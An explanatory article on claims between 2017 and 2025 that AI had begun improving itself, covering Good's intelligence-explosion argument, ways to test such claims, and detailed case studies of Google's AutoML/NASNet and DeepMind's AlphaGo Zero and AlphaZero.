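# Premature claims that AI had begun building and improving itself, 2017 to 2025

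## What self-improvement means and how to test a claim of it

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system produces a better AI system, which is then better at producing the next one. Between 2017 and 2025, laboratories, executives, startups and journalists announced several times that this process, or something close to it, had begun. Some of the announcements were false, some misdescribed a real result, and some were premature. The idea of recursive self-improvement is much older than the systems in these announcements.

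It goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument in a single paragraph, which the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes. In steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
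2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Such a machine, Good concluded, would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good's argument is weakest in its step from one better machine to an explosion. Even if a machine can design a better one, the new machine may be only slightly better, and the next improvement may be harder to design. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky cites, called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": if a system's intelligence rises by some amount, the intelligence of the systems it can design rises by the same amount. Yudkowsky treated the size of these gains as an open problem. Good also started from a machine that already surpasses everyone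 at everything. No system from 2017 to 2025 did, so his argument alone gives no reason to think that any of them had started an explosion.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California; *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a 2001 text of his as its source. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, he meant self-improvement that increases the capacity to improve, rather than better performance at some task. A program that translates better after practice has improved, but the improvement is recursive only if the program also becomes better at improving itself. Hall (2007) points out in *Self-improving AI* that self-improvement was already among the proposed topics of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the field's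 founding meeting, and that attempts to build a self-improving system had failed in the half century since.

### Three things under one name

A headline along the lines of "AI is now improving AI" can refer to three quite different arrangements.

Developers may simply be using AI as a tool. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The useful measure here is research acceleration, meaning how much the use of AI speeds up AI development. The effect can be large. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports a November 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that models at the AI company Anthropic had been improving at about twice the earlier rate,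 mostly because of AI assistance. But when AI is used as a tool, people still decide what to build and whether it worked.

An AI system can also improve one component of an AI system. In 2022, for instance, researchers used AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's running time. The program that found the method might run a little faster with it, but it would not get better at searching. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a change to one component does not necessarily improve a system's general ability to do research.

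The strongest form of self-improvement is a closed loop, in which the improved system carries out the next round of improvement without people supplying the essential steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement in this sense, as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In mid-2026 the company wrote, "We are not there yet." A closed loop could be one program rewriting its own code, or a whole laboratory's worth of AI agents, automated tests and computers, in which case the "self" needs careful definition.

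Some sources use the term for more than the closed loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even where humans do almost all the work and where the gains soon fade, and Fortune found that the leading companies define it differently. A reader can therefore take an engineer's claim to mean a closed loop when the engineer was truthfully describing something weaker. The research literature has the same problem on a larger scale. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improved and who checked the improvement. Nearly all the papers described systems that improved against a fixed measure while people audited the outcome, but they did so under many different "self-" names.

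### The parts of an AI system

When testing a claim of self-improvement, it matters which component of the system changed. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". The architecture is the layout of the chain, including how many layers of steps it has, how wide they are, and which layer feeds which. The weights are the numbers inside, often billions of them, and they hold what the network has learned. Training is the procedure that sets the weights. A training program feeds the network examples, measures how far off its outputs are, adjusts every weight to shrink the error, and repeats this many times. Reinforcement learning is a variant for cases with no right answer to copy, in which the system tries things and the training program adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score. Someone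 has to write the training program, gather the examples and choose the architecture beforehand. Improving the architecture does not change the training program, and improving the weights changes neither of them.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. It does nothing until prompted, and its weights stay fixed between training runs. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the ordinary program around the model that prompts it, stores its notes and runs its commands. An agent is a language model in a scaffold, taking a series of actions towards a goal. An agent can edit its own scaffold fairly easily, because the scaffold is readable code and language models can write code. Changing its weights usefully is harder, because that takes a training run, with the data and computers it requires. "The AI rewrote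 itself" nearly always sounds like a claim about the weights, but it may well describe a change to a few hundred lines of scaffold.

### Why one improvement is not an explosion

Suppose an AI system changes itself and raises its score by 10 points. The improved system makes another change worth 5 points, then one worth 2.5, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every round improves the system, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points, however many rounds there are. In general, if each gain is *k* times the previous one and *k* is below 1, the total cannot exceed the first gain divided by (1 − *k*). If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no upper limit.

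| Each gain compared with the last | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| half as large | 19.4 | 19.98 | just under 20 | 20 |
| one tenth smaller | 41 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| the same | 50 | 100 | 200 | none |
| one tenth larger | 61 | 159 | 573 | none |

All four rows begin with a gain of 10 points in the first round. If a result is announced after that round, no one can know which row the system is in. Even results from several rounds can mislead, because a gain that shrinks by a tenth each round looks healthy for quite a while.

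Yudkowsky explains the same threshold with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, where *k* was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. As Enrico Fermi's team drew out a control rod in small steps, the neutron level rose and levelled off several times. Once *k* passed 1, reaching 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. Yudkowsky uses this as a simple starting point and says explicitly that it is not evidence that AI behaves like uranium. He calls the case where *k* is below 1 an "intelligence fizzle". In a 2008 post titled *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he had made the strong claim that a process turned on itself should either flatline or shoot up, and that progress at anything like a human pace was very unlikely. In his later paper, he seriously considers a middle case in which *k* is slightly above 1, roughly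 as it seems to be for the world economy.

Capability can grow without limit and still not explode. If every round of improvement adds 10 points and takes a year, the system gains 10 points a year forever. An explosion needs gains that compound or rounds that get shorter. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, so even equal gains add up to infinite capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if the time per round stays fixed, capability cannot reach infinity by any finite date, however fast the gains grow. No one expects a real system to reach infinity, but the time per round still matters in practice, because a self-improvement loop can go no faster than the experiments and training runs it has to wait for.

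### Four questions

The same four questions apply to every claim of self-improvement.

1. What did the system change?
2. Who chose the goal, the options and the score?
3. Did the result make the improver better at improving?
4. Did the gains continue, and against what baseline?

A system can do badly on the last two and still be an excellent piece of work. Most useful software does.

The distinctions above between architecture, weights, training program and scaffold are mostly enough to identify what changed. It also matters whether the change persists, because only persistent changes can build on one another. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates a correction to a single answer, which is gone when the task is over, from a change that lasts and affects later tasks.

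It is easy to overlook who chose the goal, the options and the score, because those choices are made before the machine starts. If engineers list the possible designs and a program finds the best one, the engineers have done part of the designing. The choice of score matters just as much. Chen, Wang and Qu observe that every improvement loop amounts to a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". The claim is safest with a checkable score, one that a machine can compute easily and reliably, such as a won game or a passed test. It is much weaker when a model grades its own work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment in which a model's built-in judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden check did not change.

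Even an honest score can rise when the system has not improved. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a program that tries 99 changes to a system, none of which makes any difference. It scores each change on a noisy test and keeps any that beats the best score so far. On average, it will keep about four changes and report a gain of 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. On a fresh test, the expected gain is zero. In real loops, errors on a shared test tend to be correlated, so the figures would differ, but the calculation shows why a rising curve on the test that guided the search is weak evidence of improvement. The obvious remedy is a fresh test. Of the 90 studies they examined that called their own systems recursive self-improvement, 60% reported results on tasks that had played no part in choosing the changes.

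Self-improvement is recursive only if the improver itself gets better at improving. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 essay, describes a friend who has just heard about compound interest, buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 and looks forward to spending the $500 it pays every year. The friend used earlier earnings to raise their earning power once, but nothing compounds because the $500 is never reinvested. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose scheme Zhang and colleagues adopt, makes the same distinction. His "weak" recursive self-improvement covers systems that optimise performance within a fixed method and meet diminishing returns, while his "strong" kind improves the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues judged in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong kind.

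What Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test checks whether an improver has got better by giving its earlier and later versions the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing what they produce. A better final product is not enough evidence, and neither is a larger gain in a later round. Suppose that any improver would gain 0.1 from system A and 0.8 from system B, because B has easier faults left to fix. If an early version of the improver works on A and a later version on B, the later one looks eight times as good even though it is no better. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison and only 4 ran a swap test. Coding papers takes judgement (two independent readings agreed on 72% of the comparisons before the researchers settled the differences), so the true number could be a little higher or lower, but it would still be small.

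Claims of continuing gains need a baseline, the simpler method or unaided human against which one compares a result. A system may climb from 40% to 60% on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, but the original system may also reach 60% with the same amount of computing if it tries each task many times and keeps its best attempt. Researchers also need to rule out luck by running the whole loop again from the start. Only 22% of the 90 studies tested the results of two or more such reruns. According to Zhang and colleagues' review, self-improvement loops as of mid-2026 usually levelled off quickly when left to run on their own.

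In each of the following nine cases, from 2017 to 2025, either the makers publicly presented their work as AI building, teaching or improving itself, or the press and the public widely took it that way. Because these are prominent claims rather than a representative sample, they can't show how often claims of self-improvement fail. The evidence also varies in quality. Some of the systems have detailed published results, while at least one case rests on a rumour about work that its laboratory had not published.

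## Google's AutoML and the "AI child", 2017

On 17 May 2017 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, introduced AutoML at the company's annual developer conference. In this project, run by the research group Google Brain, one neural network designed others. Analytics India Magazine (2017) reported that Pichai called the candidate designs "baby neural nets" and said that another network searched through them until it found the best one. According to Futurism's *Google's AutoML* (2017), he also recalled the team joking that they had achieved "AI inception", after the Christopher Nolan film about dreams inside dreams.

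Google's stated purpose for the project was fairly modest. Machine learning experts were scarce, and they took a long time to design a network. In Google's *Making AI work for everyone*, Pichai hoped that within three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to design networks for their own needs, which at the time only "a few PhDs" could do. But he also said in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* that AutoML "could accelerate the whole field". When the magazine asked Quoc Le and Barret Zoph, who ran the experiments, whether they were about to put themselves out of a job, they laughed. Futurism went further than Google and imagined a cycle in which human advances lead to machine-made ones, which give people better tools, "and so on".

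The word "child" also came from Google. Le and Zoph (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, used it for a design that the first network, the controller, proposes for training and testing. Journalists took the family metaphor further. In October The Next Web wrote, in *Google's AI can create better machine-learning code than the researchers* (2017), that the robot student had become "the self-replicating master". In November Google announced a stronger result, an image-recognition network called NASNet, and the headlines became more dramatic. Alphr, in *Google's AI builds its own AI child*, joked that historians would one day date humanity's downfall to this moment, then told readers that the child could only recognise images. HotHardware ran the headline *Google Supercomputer Gives Birth To An AI Child Unencumbered By Puny Humans*. The most widely shared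 version seems to have been a Futurism article that ScienceAlert reprinted. Slashdot readers discussed it in early December under the title *Google's AI Built an AI that Outperforms Any Made By Humans*.

ScienceAlert reported that AutoML had tested NASNet, used the results to improve it, and repeated this thousands of times, which makes it sound like a parent training one child. Google's program did something closer to testing thousands of different network designs and keeping the best.

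### How the search worked

Image-recognition networks in 2017 were mostly convolutional. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, perhaps 3 by 3, across a picture and computes a weighted sum at every position, so the network can detect the same edge or texture wherever it appears. Researchers had spent years working out good ways to stack and connect these operations. Neural architecture search automates this work.

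Google's first attempts searched for a whole network at once and worked only on small datasets. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) describes the narrower search that produced NASNet. The researchers fixed the overall layout by hand, as a long stack of repeated modules called cells. A "normal" cell keeps the height and width of its input, and a "reduction" cell halves them. The search had to find only two designs, because all the normal cells in a network share one and all the reduction cells share the other, though each cell has its own weights. The researchers decided how many cells to stack and how wide to make them.

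A cell consists of five blocks, and the controller makes five choices for each block:

1. It picks an input, either the output of one of the two preceding cells or that of an earlier block in the same cell.
2. It picks a second input from the same options.
3. It picks an operation to apply to the first input.
4. It picks an operation to apply to the second input.
5. It picks a way to combine the two results, by adding them or by placing them side by side.

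For choices 3 and 4, the controller picked from 13 operations: eight kinds of convolution, four kinds of pooling (which replaces each small patch of numbers with its average or maximum) and leaving the input unchanged. Zoph and colleagues chose these operations because they were already common in published networks.

A full design takes 50 choices, 25 for each type of cell. The controller held a probability for every option and drew its choices at random from those probabilities. A training program then built a small network to that design and trained it briefly, for 20 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. The design's score was the network's accuracy on 5,000 pictures held back from training. After each batch of 20 designs, reinforcement learning adjusted the controller's weights slightly, making the choices behind a design more probable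 if it had scored better than the recent average and less probable if it had scored worse. The search stopped after 20,000 designs. Zoph and colleagues then trained the best 250 fully and kept the most accurate.

The number of possible cells follows from the rules. The first block chooses between two inputs, the second among three, and so on up to six for the fifth, and each block chooses twice:

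- inputs: (2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6)² = 518,400 ways
- operations: 13¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ ways
- combinations: 2⁵ = 32 ways

Multiplied together, these give about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possible cells, and about 5 × 10³⁶ pairs of a normal and a reduction cell. The count includes some duplicates, since swapping the two halves of a block makes no real difference. No person could look through such a space, and the controller sampled only a tiny fraction of it. But every cell in the space was built from the same 13 familiar operations and placed in a familiar layout. However long the search ran, it could not have added a fourteenth operation or changed how the cells were stacked. Zoph and colleagues named the design of the search space, which was their own work, as the paper's main contribution.

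### What NASNet achieved

The search used 500 graphics processors (GPUs) for four days, and the team's earlier search used 800 for 28 days. A footnote in the paper gives the totals as 2,000 and 22,400 "GPU-hours", but these figures are GPU-days. In hours they would be 48,000 and 537,600, so anyone who quotes the footnote understates the computing time by a factor of 24.

The researchers then stacked more copies of the winning cells into a larger network and trained it from scratch on ImageNet, a much harder benchmark with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. The network classified 82.7% of the test pictures correctly, 1.2 points above the best published human design. However, an unpublished human design, SENet, had also reached 82.7%. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) acknowledged the tie in *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection*, the blog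 post that announced NASNet, but ScienceAlert reported that NASNet had beaten every other system.

NASNet was more efficient than SENet, needing 23.8 billion arithmetic operations per picture against SENet's 42.3 billion. A small version suited to phones reached 74.0% accuracy, about three points above the best human design that used a similar amount of computation. As part of a system that locates objects in a picture, NASNet raised the best published score by four points, to 43.1%. ScienceAlert reported this last gain as "4 percent more efficient" and described the task as spotting objects in real-time video, although the benchmarks used still pictures.

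NASNet's results on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on things other than its design. The largest NASNet got 2.40% of the test pictures wrong, and the previous record, held by a hand-designed network called Shake-Shake, was 2.56%. Both networks were trained with cutout, which blanks out a square of each training picture so that the network cannot rely on any single detail. Without cutout, Shake-Shake did better, with an error rate of 2.86% against NASNet's 2.97%. These are differences of 16 and 11 pictures in 10,000, so there is little basis for calling either network better. Zoph and colleagues also invented a training technique for NASNet that randomly drops connections at a rate that rises during training, and they reported that it significantly improved the final accuracy.

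### The controller stayed as it was

NASNet, the "child", could classify pictures but could not propose designs. The controller, which did the improving, was a small recurrent network (one that reads or writes a sequence a step at a time) with a single layer of 100 units. It was an LSTM, a standard type dating from 1997. Its weights changed during the search, and in that sense it learned to design better cells, but it learned only which items on this menu tended to score well on CIFAR-10. Its architecture, learning rule and menu stayed fixed, and the system did not use NASNet to improve the controller.

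Google's earlier search had also designed a recurrent cell for predicting the next word of a text. The controller was itself a recurrent network, so the researchers could have tried something more recursive by rebuilding it around that cell and checking whether the new controller found better designs than the old one. The controller in the NASNet paper is still an ordinary LSTM.

MIT Technology Review reported in May 2017 that Google's system beat human designs on the language task. Two years later, *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared published results by perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts the next word better. The machine-designed network from Google's original search had a perplexity of 64.0, while a human-designed LSTM that had been trained more carefully had 57.3.

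Zoph and colleagues estimated that the NASNet search was about seven times as efficient as the earlier project's, even after allowing for faster GPUs. The gain came from the researchers' redesign of the search, which looked for a cell on a small dataset and then transferred it to a large one.

### Random search as a baseline

Zoph and colleagues compared the controller with random search, which drew the same number of designs from the same menu. If random search had done as well, the good results would have owed more to the menu than to the controller. The controller's best design was more than one percentage point more accurate than the best from random search, and its top 5 and top 25 were also better on average. They measured this after the short 20-pass training, so the gap may not carry over to fully trained networks. The gap was also smaller than in their earlier work, and they concluded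 that the menu was good enough for random search to do reasonably well.

Most laboratories could not properly check the search, because each run took a thousand GPU-days or more and Google had not released its search code. Outsiders could test later methods that needed less computation. Most of these rely on weight sharing, in which the program trains one large network containing all the candidates, and each candidate uses that network's weights instead of being trained separately. This reduces the computation from thousands of GPU-days to a few.

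Li and Talwalkar, of Carnegie Mellon University, compared two of the leading methods, ENAS and DARTS, with random search. In their simplest version, a program drew designs at random, trained each one briefly, and gave only the top quarter a longer run, repeating this until a few designs were fully trained. They also tried random search with weight sharing. Their table of error rates on CIFAR-10 includes these results:

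| Network | How the design was chosen | Average error | Millions of weights | Search cost (GPU-days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shake-Shake | by people | 2.56% | 26.2 | – |
| NASNet-A | trained controller | 2.65% | 3.3 | 2,000 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | gradient-based search | 2.78% | 3.3 | 10 |
| Random search, weight sharing | at random | 2.85% | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| Random search, early stopping | at random | 3.03% | 2.2 | 9 |
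| Random search, as DARTS's makers ran it | at random | 3.29% | 3.2 | 4 |

ENAS had published a best error of 2.89%, and the best run of the early-stopping version reached 2.85%. Random search roughly matched ENAS and came close to DARTS. It had looked much weaker in the earlier papers partly because they tested so few random designs. DARTS tried 24 and ENAS just one, whereas Li and Talwalkar's program tried more than 700. NASNet still has the lowest error of the small networks in the table, but it used a different menu and about 200 times as much computing, so the table can't show how much its controller contributed.

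Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2018. None was exactly reproducible, because some had released no code and the rest did not give the random seeds, the starting numbers that fix a program's chance decisions. The seed alone can change the outcome. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their own weight-sharing search five more times, the average error over all six runs was 2.92%, compared with 2.85% for the first.

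*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) used an even weaker baseline: a single design drawn at random and trained, without trying any others. This was repeated with different seeds. The three search methods tested averaged between 96.6% and 96.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 96.4% for the random designs. On the language task, two of the three did worse than random. Weight sharing was partly to blame, because the search methods learned from scores that were a poor guide to which designs were good. In a smaller space where the true quality of every design was known, the correlation between the weight-sharing ranking and the true ranking was only about 0.2 for image networks and zero for language networks.

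Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the test to eight methods and five image datasets. They compared the average design that each method found with the average random design from the same menu. The search method came out behind in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, its largest improvement over random designs was 0.69 percentage points. By contrast, switching between a simple and an elaborate training recipe changed the accuracy of the same random designs by more than three points. The researchers also trained 214 random designs from the menu that DARTS uses, and every one scored between 96.18% and 97.56%, so even the worst of them performed well.

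In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) applied the idea outside the usual search spaces. They connected operations using standard mathematical methods for generating random graphs, and some of the resulting networks were competitive on ImageNet.

Biderman and Scheirer wrote in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) that architecture search "by and large does not work", because its practitioners had not compared their methods with chance. The evidence doesn't quite support that, especially for NASNet. Yu and colleagues found that search beat random choice by a significant margin once they dropped weight sharing and trained image networks separately, which is closer to what Google had done in 2017. Random search also leaves room for improvement in some search spaces. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019)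 used a collection of about 423,000 designs whose accuracy was already known. Random search through 2,000 of them reached 93.66% on average, while the best design in the collection scored 94.18%.

Both results fit how random search works. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a random search that tries *k* designs will typically find one in about the top 100/*k* per cent, or the top tenth of a per cent with 1,000 tries. That is more than enough when the menu is full of good designs, but not in a large space where good designs are very rare, and the survey cites work in which random search did poorly in such spaces. A well-designed menu therefore makes a search method look good and also makes it hard to show that the method was needed. Most likely, NASNet's controller made a real contribution, but the result came mostly from the menu and the training.

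Lindauer and Hutter (2019) wrote in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* that the critical papers had led to "serious scepticism of outsiders", and they responded with a checklist for researchers. Its items include releasing code, running methods with several seeds, and comparing them with both a single random design and a random search.

### Architecture search after 2017

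Google turned AutoML into a product within months. 9to5Google's *Google's Cloud AutoML service handles all the heavy work* described a service for businesses and developers without expertise in machine learning, the use Pichai had originally promoted.

Defenders of architecture search can also point to later designs that people used or learned from. Quoc Le co-authored three of the best known. EfficientNet, from 2019, was a very popular family of image networks that were accurate and needed relatively little computing. An automated search found the smallest member, and Google's researchers then worked out a rule for enlarging it. The other two designs began from the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. For the Evolved Transformer, also from 2019, a program made random changes to the transformer, kept the better variants and changed those again, and the result was better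 at translation. Primer, from 2021, came from a similar search that used much more basic operations. Its two most useful changes were small. One squared the output of a simple function, and the other added a small convolution to the part of the network that relates words to one another. Both reduced the computing needed to train a language model to a given quality.

In each of these cases, though, a program started from a human design, and neither transformer variant replaced the original. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, had published the transformer in June 2017, less than a month after Pichai's keynote. It relies on attention, an operation that lets a network weigh every word in a text against every other. Attention was not among the operations NASNet's search could choose from, so the search could not have found the transformer. Language models in 2025 and 2026 still mostly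 followed the transformer's general design, with modifications made largely by people.

Cost is probably one reason. NASNet's method involved training 20,000 small networks and relied on the best of them staying the best when enlarged. No one can afford to train a large language model thousands of times, and a design that wins at small scale may not win at large scale. For years, developers could also get bigger gains by giving the transformer more data and computing power than by looking for a replacement.

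Research on architecture search has continued as a specialism, but random search still often matches or beats more elaborate methods on a fixed budget, and the survey *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) recommends it as a strong baseline. The general arrangement of 2017, in which a program proposes candidates and an automatic test scores them, has also been used outside architecture search, notably in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 system, where a language model writes the candidates as computer code.

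## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, 2017: programs that taught themselves games

In October 2017, five months after Sundar Pichai introduced Google's AutoML, DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published AlphaGo Zero. This program for playing the board game Go fed its results back into its own training, whereas AutoML never used the networks it designed to improve its own search. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned by self-play, meaning games against copies of itself. Within three days it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In December DeepMind published AlphaZero, which used almost the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and overtook a leading chess program after four hours of training.

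Earlier versions of AlphaGo had first trained on thousands of human games. In the October announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the new program "becomes its own teacher" and was no longer held back by the limits of human knowledge. They wrote that each round of training made the program slightly stronger, so its games became better training material for the next round. KDnuggets' *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) called the program the most significant research advance in AI. The headline on Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) went too far, because the program learned to play Go using a learning method that people had designed and that did not change.

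### The training cycle

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero each use a single neural network with two outputs. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for every possible move, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. It also predicts the result with a number between −1 (the player to move will lose) and 1 (that player will win). The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats these steps:

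1. The program runs a tree search from the current position, which means that it plays out possible continuations in simulation. Each simulation follows moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network predicts the result from there, and the program adds that prediction to the average for every move along the way.
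2. After 800 simulations (1,600 in AlphaGo Zero), the program counts how often the search tried each move. It turns these counts into a second set of probabilities and uses them to choose its move.
3. The same network and search play the other side, until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. The program stores every position from the game with the search's probabilities and the final result.
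5. A training program adjusts the network's weights so that its first guesses come closer to the search's probabilities and its predictions come closer to the actual results. The adjusted network plays the next games.

AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero dropped this check and always played with the latest weights.

The training program minimises a quantity called the loss, which measures how wrong the network was. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give it for a single position as:

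*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

- *z* is the result of the game for the player to move: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
- *v* is the network's prediction of *z*.
- **π** is the list of move probabilities from the search.
- **p** is the network's own list for the same moves. The middle term multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign.
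- *θ* stands for all the network's weights, and ‖*θ*‖² is the sum of their squares.
- *c* is a small constant. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise accidents of particular games.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the search returns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The middle term is then about 1.19, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.64 if the network matched the search. If the network had predicted an outcome of 0.5 and the player went on to win, the first term adds (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The training program changes the weights to reduce both terms, so the network will give the second move a higher probability in this position and similar ones.

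### Why the search makes the loop work

A network that trained only on its own first guesses would learn nothing new about which move to play. It could learn from wins and losses, but a game gives one result for perhaps 200 moves, and that result does not show which of them were mistakes. The search gives a training target for every move it examines in full. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the search's probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than the network's own.

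The search picks stronger moves than the network alone because looking ahead brings in information that the network lacks. A chess network may highly rate a capture that loses the queen two moves later. The search plays out those two moves under the real rules, finds the loss and tries the capture less often. After training, the network gives such captures lower ratings, so the next search spends less time on them and can look further into the other moves. This stronger search then gives the network better training targets.

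This is real self-improvement. Within a training run the loop is closed, because the improved player generates the training data for the next round without human moves. But the loop improves only the player's skill at one game.

### Games, hours and chips

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the match against Lee Sedol.

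Some reports greatly understated the computing power used to train AlphaGo Zero. Scientific American said the training involved four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, but that was the number in the machine that played the match. AlphaZero later used 5,000 TPUs for 34 hours to generate 21 million games of Go. At the same speed per chip, and allowing for AlphaGo Zero's longer searches, four TPUs would have needed more than two years to generate AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games.

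Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, using 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to adjust the weights. Each finished network then played 100 games against a strong program.

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Program overtaken in training | Result of the 100-game match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
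| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo, after less than 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero's four hours of chess training, which made headlines, ran on 5,000 chips and would have taken a single chip more than two years.

The chess match drew the most criticism. AlphaZero's opponent was Stockfish, a free program that had won the 2016 computer championship. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, against AlphaZero's 80,000, but it ran 64 parallel threads with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined, and each side had exactly one minute per move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that the memory was far too small for so many threads and that the fixed time disabled the part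 of the program that decides when to spend longer on a move. He also pointed out that the version was a year old.

DeepMind addressed most of these criticisms in a fuller paper, published in *Science* in December 2018. Stockfish had more memory this time, and the games used normal tournament time limits. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. The critics were right about the conditions of the first match, but AlphaZero still won under better ones. Stockfish's developers later adopted part of AlphaZero's approach. Since 2020 their program has combined its older style of search with a small trained network, and it has won most of the main computer championships.

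### Where the gains slowed

DeepMind rated its programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie, in May 2017, about 4,800. After a longer training run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 and beat Master by 89 games to 11.

The program's rating climbed steeply at first and then more slowly. After three hours of training it chased captures like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it showed a grasp of the fundamentals. Discover reported that it needed 21 days to pass Master. From about day 3 to day 21 it therefore gained roughly 1,000 points, or nearly 60 a day. Over the last 19 days it gained fewer than 400, about 20 a day.

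AlphaZero's progress levelled off sooner in chess. It drew level with Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, and its 64% score in the final match corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. More than half of the training therefore added only about that much to a program that had started from random moves. This figure is rough because the ratings during training came from games at one second per move. Draws also compress the rating scale. Many experts believe that perfect chess ends in a draw, and if so, the better player wins fewer games as both players approach perfect play.

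The improved network made later training games better, so the loop improved part of the system that was doing the improving. The rest stayed fixed: the search procedure, the loss function, the network's architecture and the rule for adjusting the weights. The program also did not become a better learner in general. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, which is why Silver and colleagues started again from random weights for each game.

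### Yudkowsky and Hanson on fast takeoff

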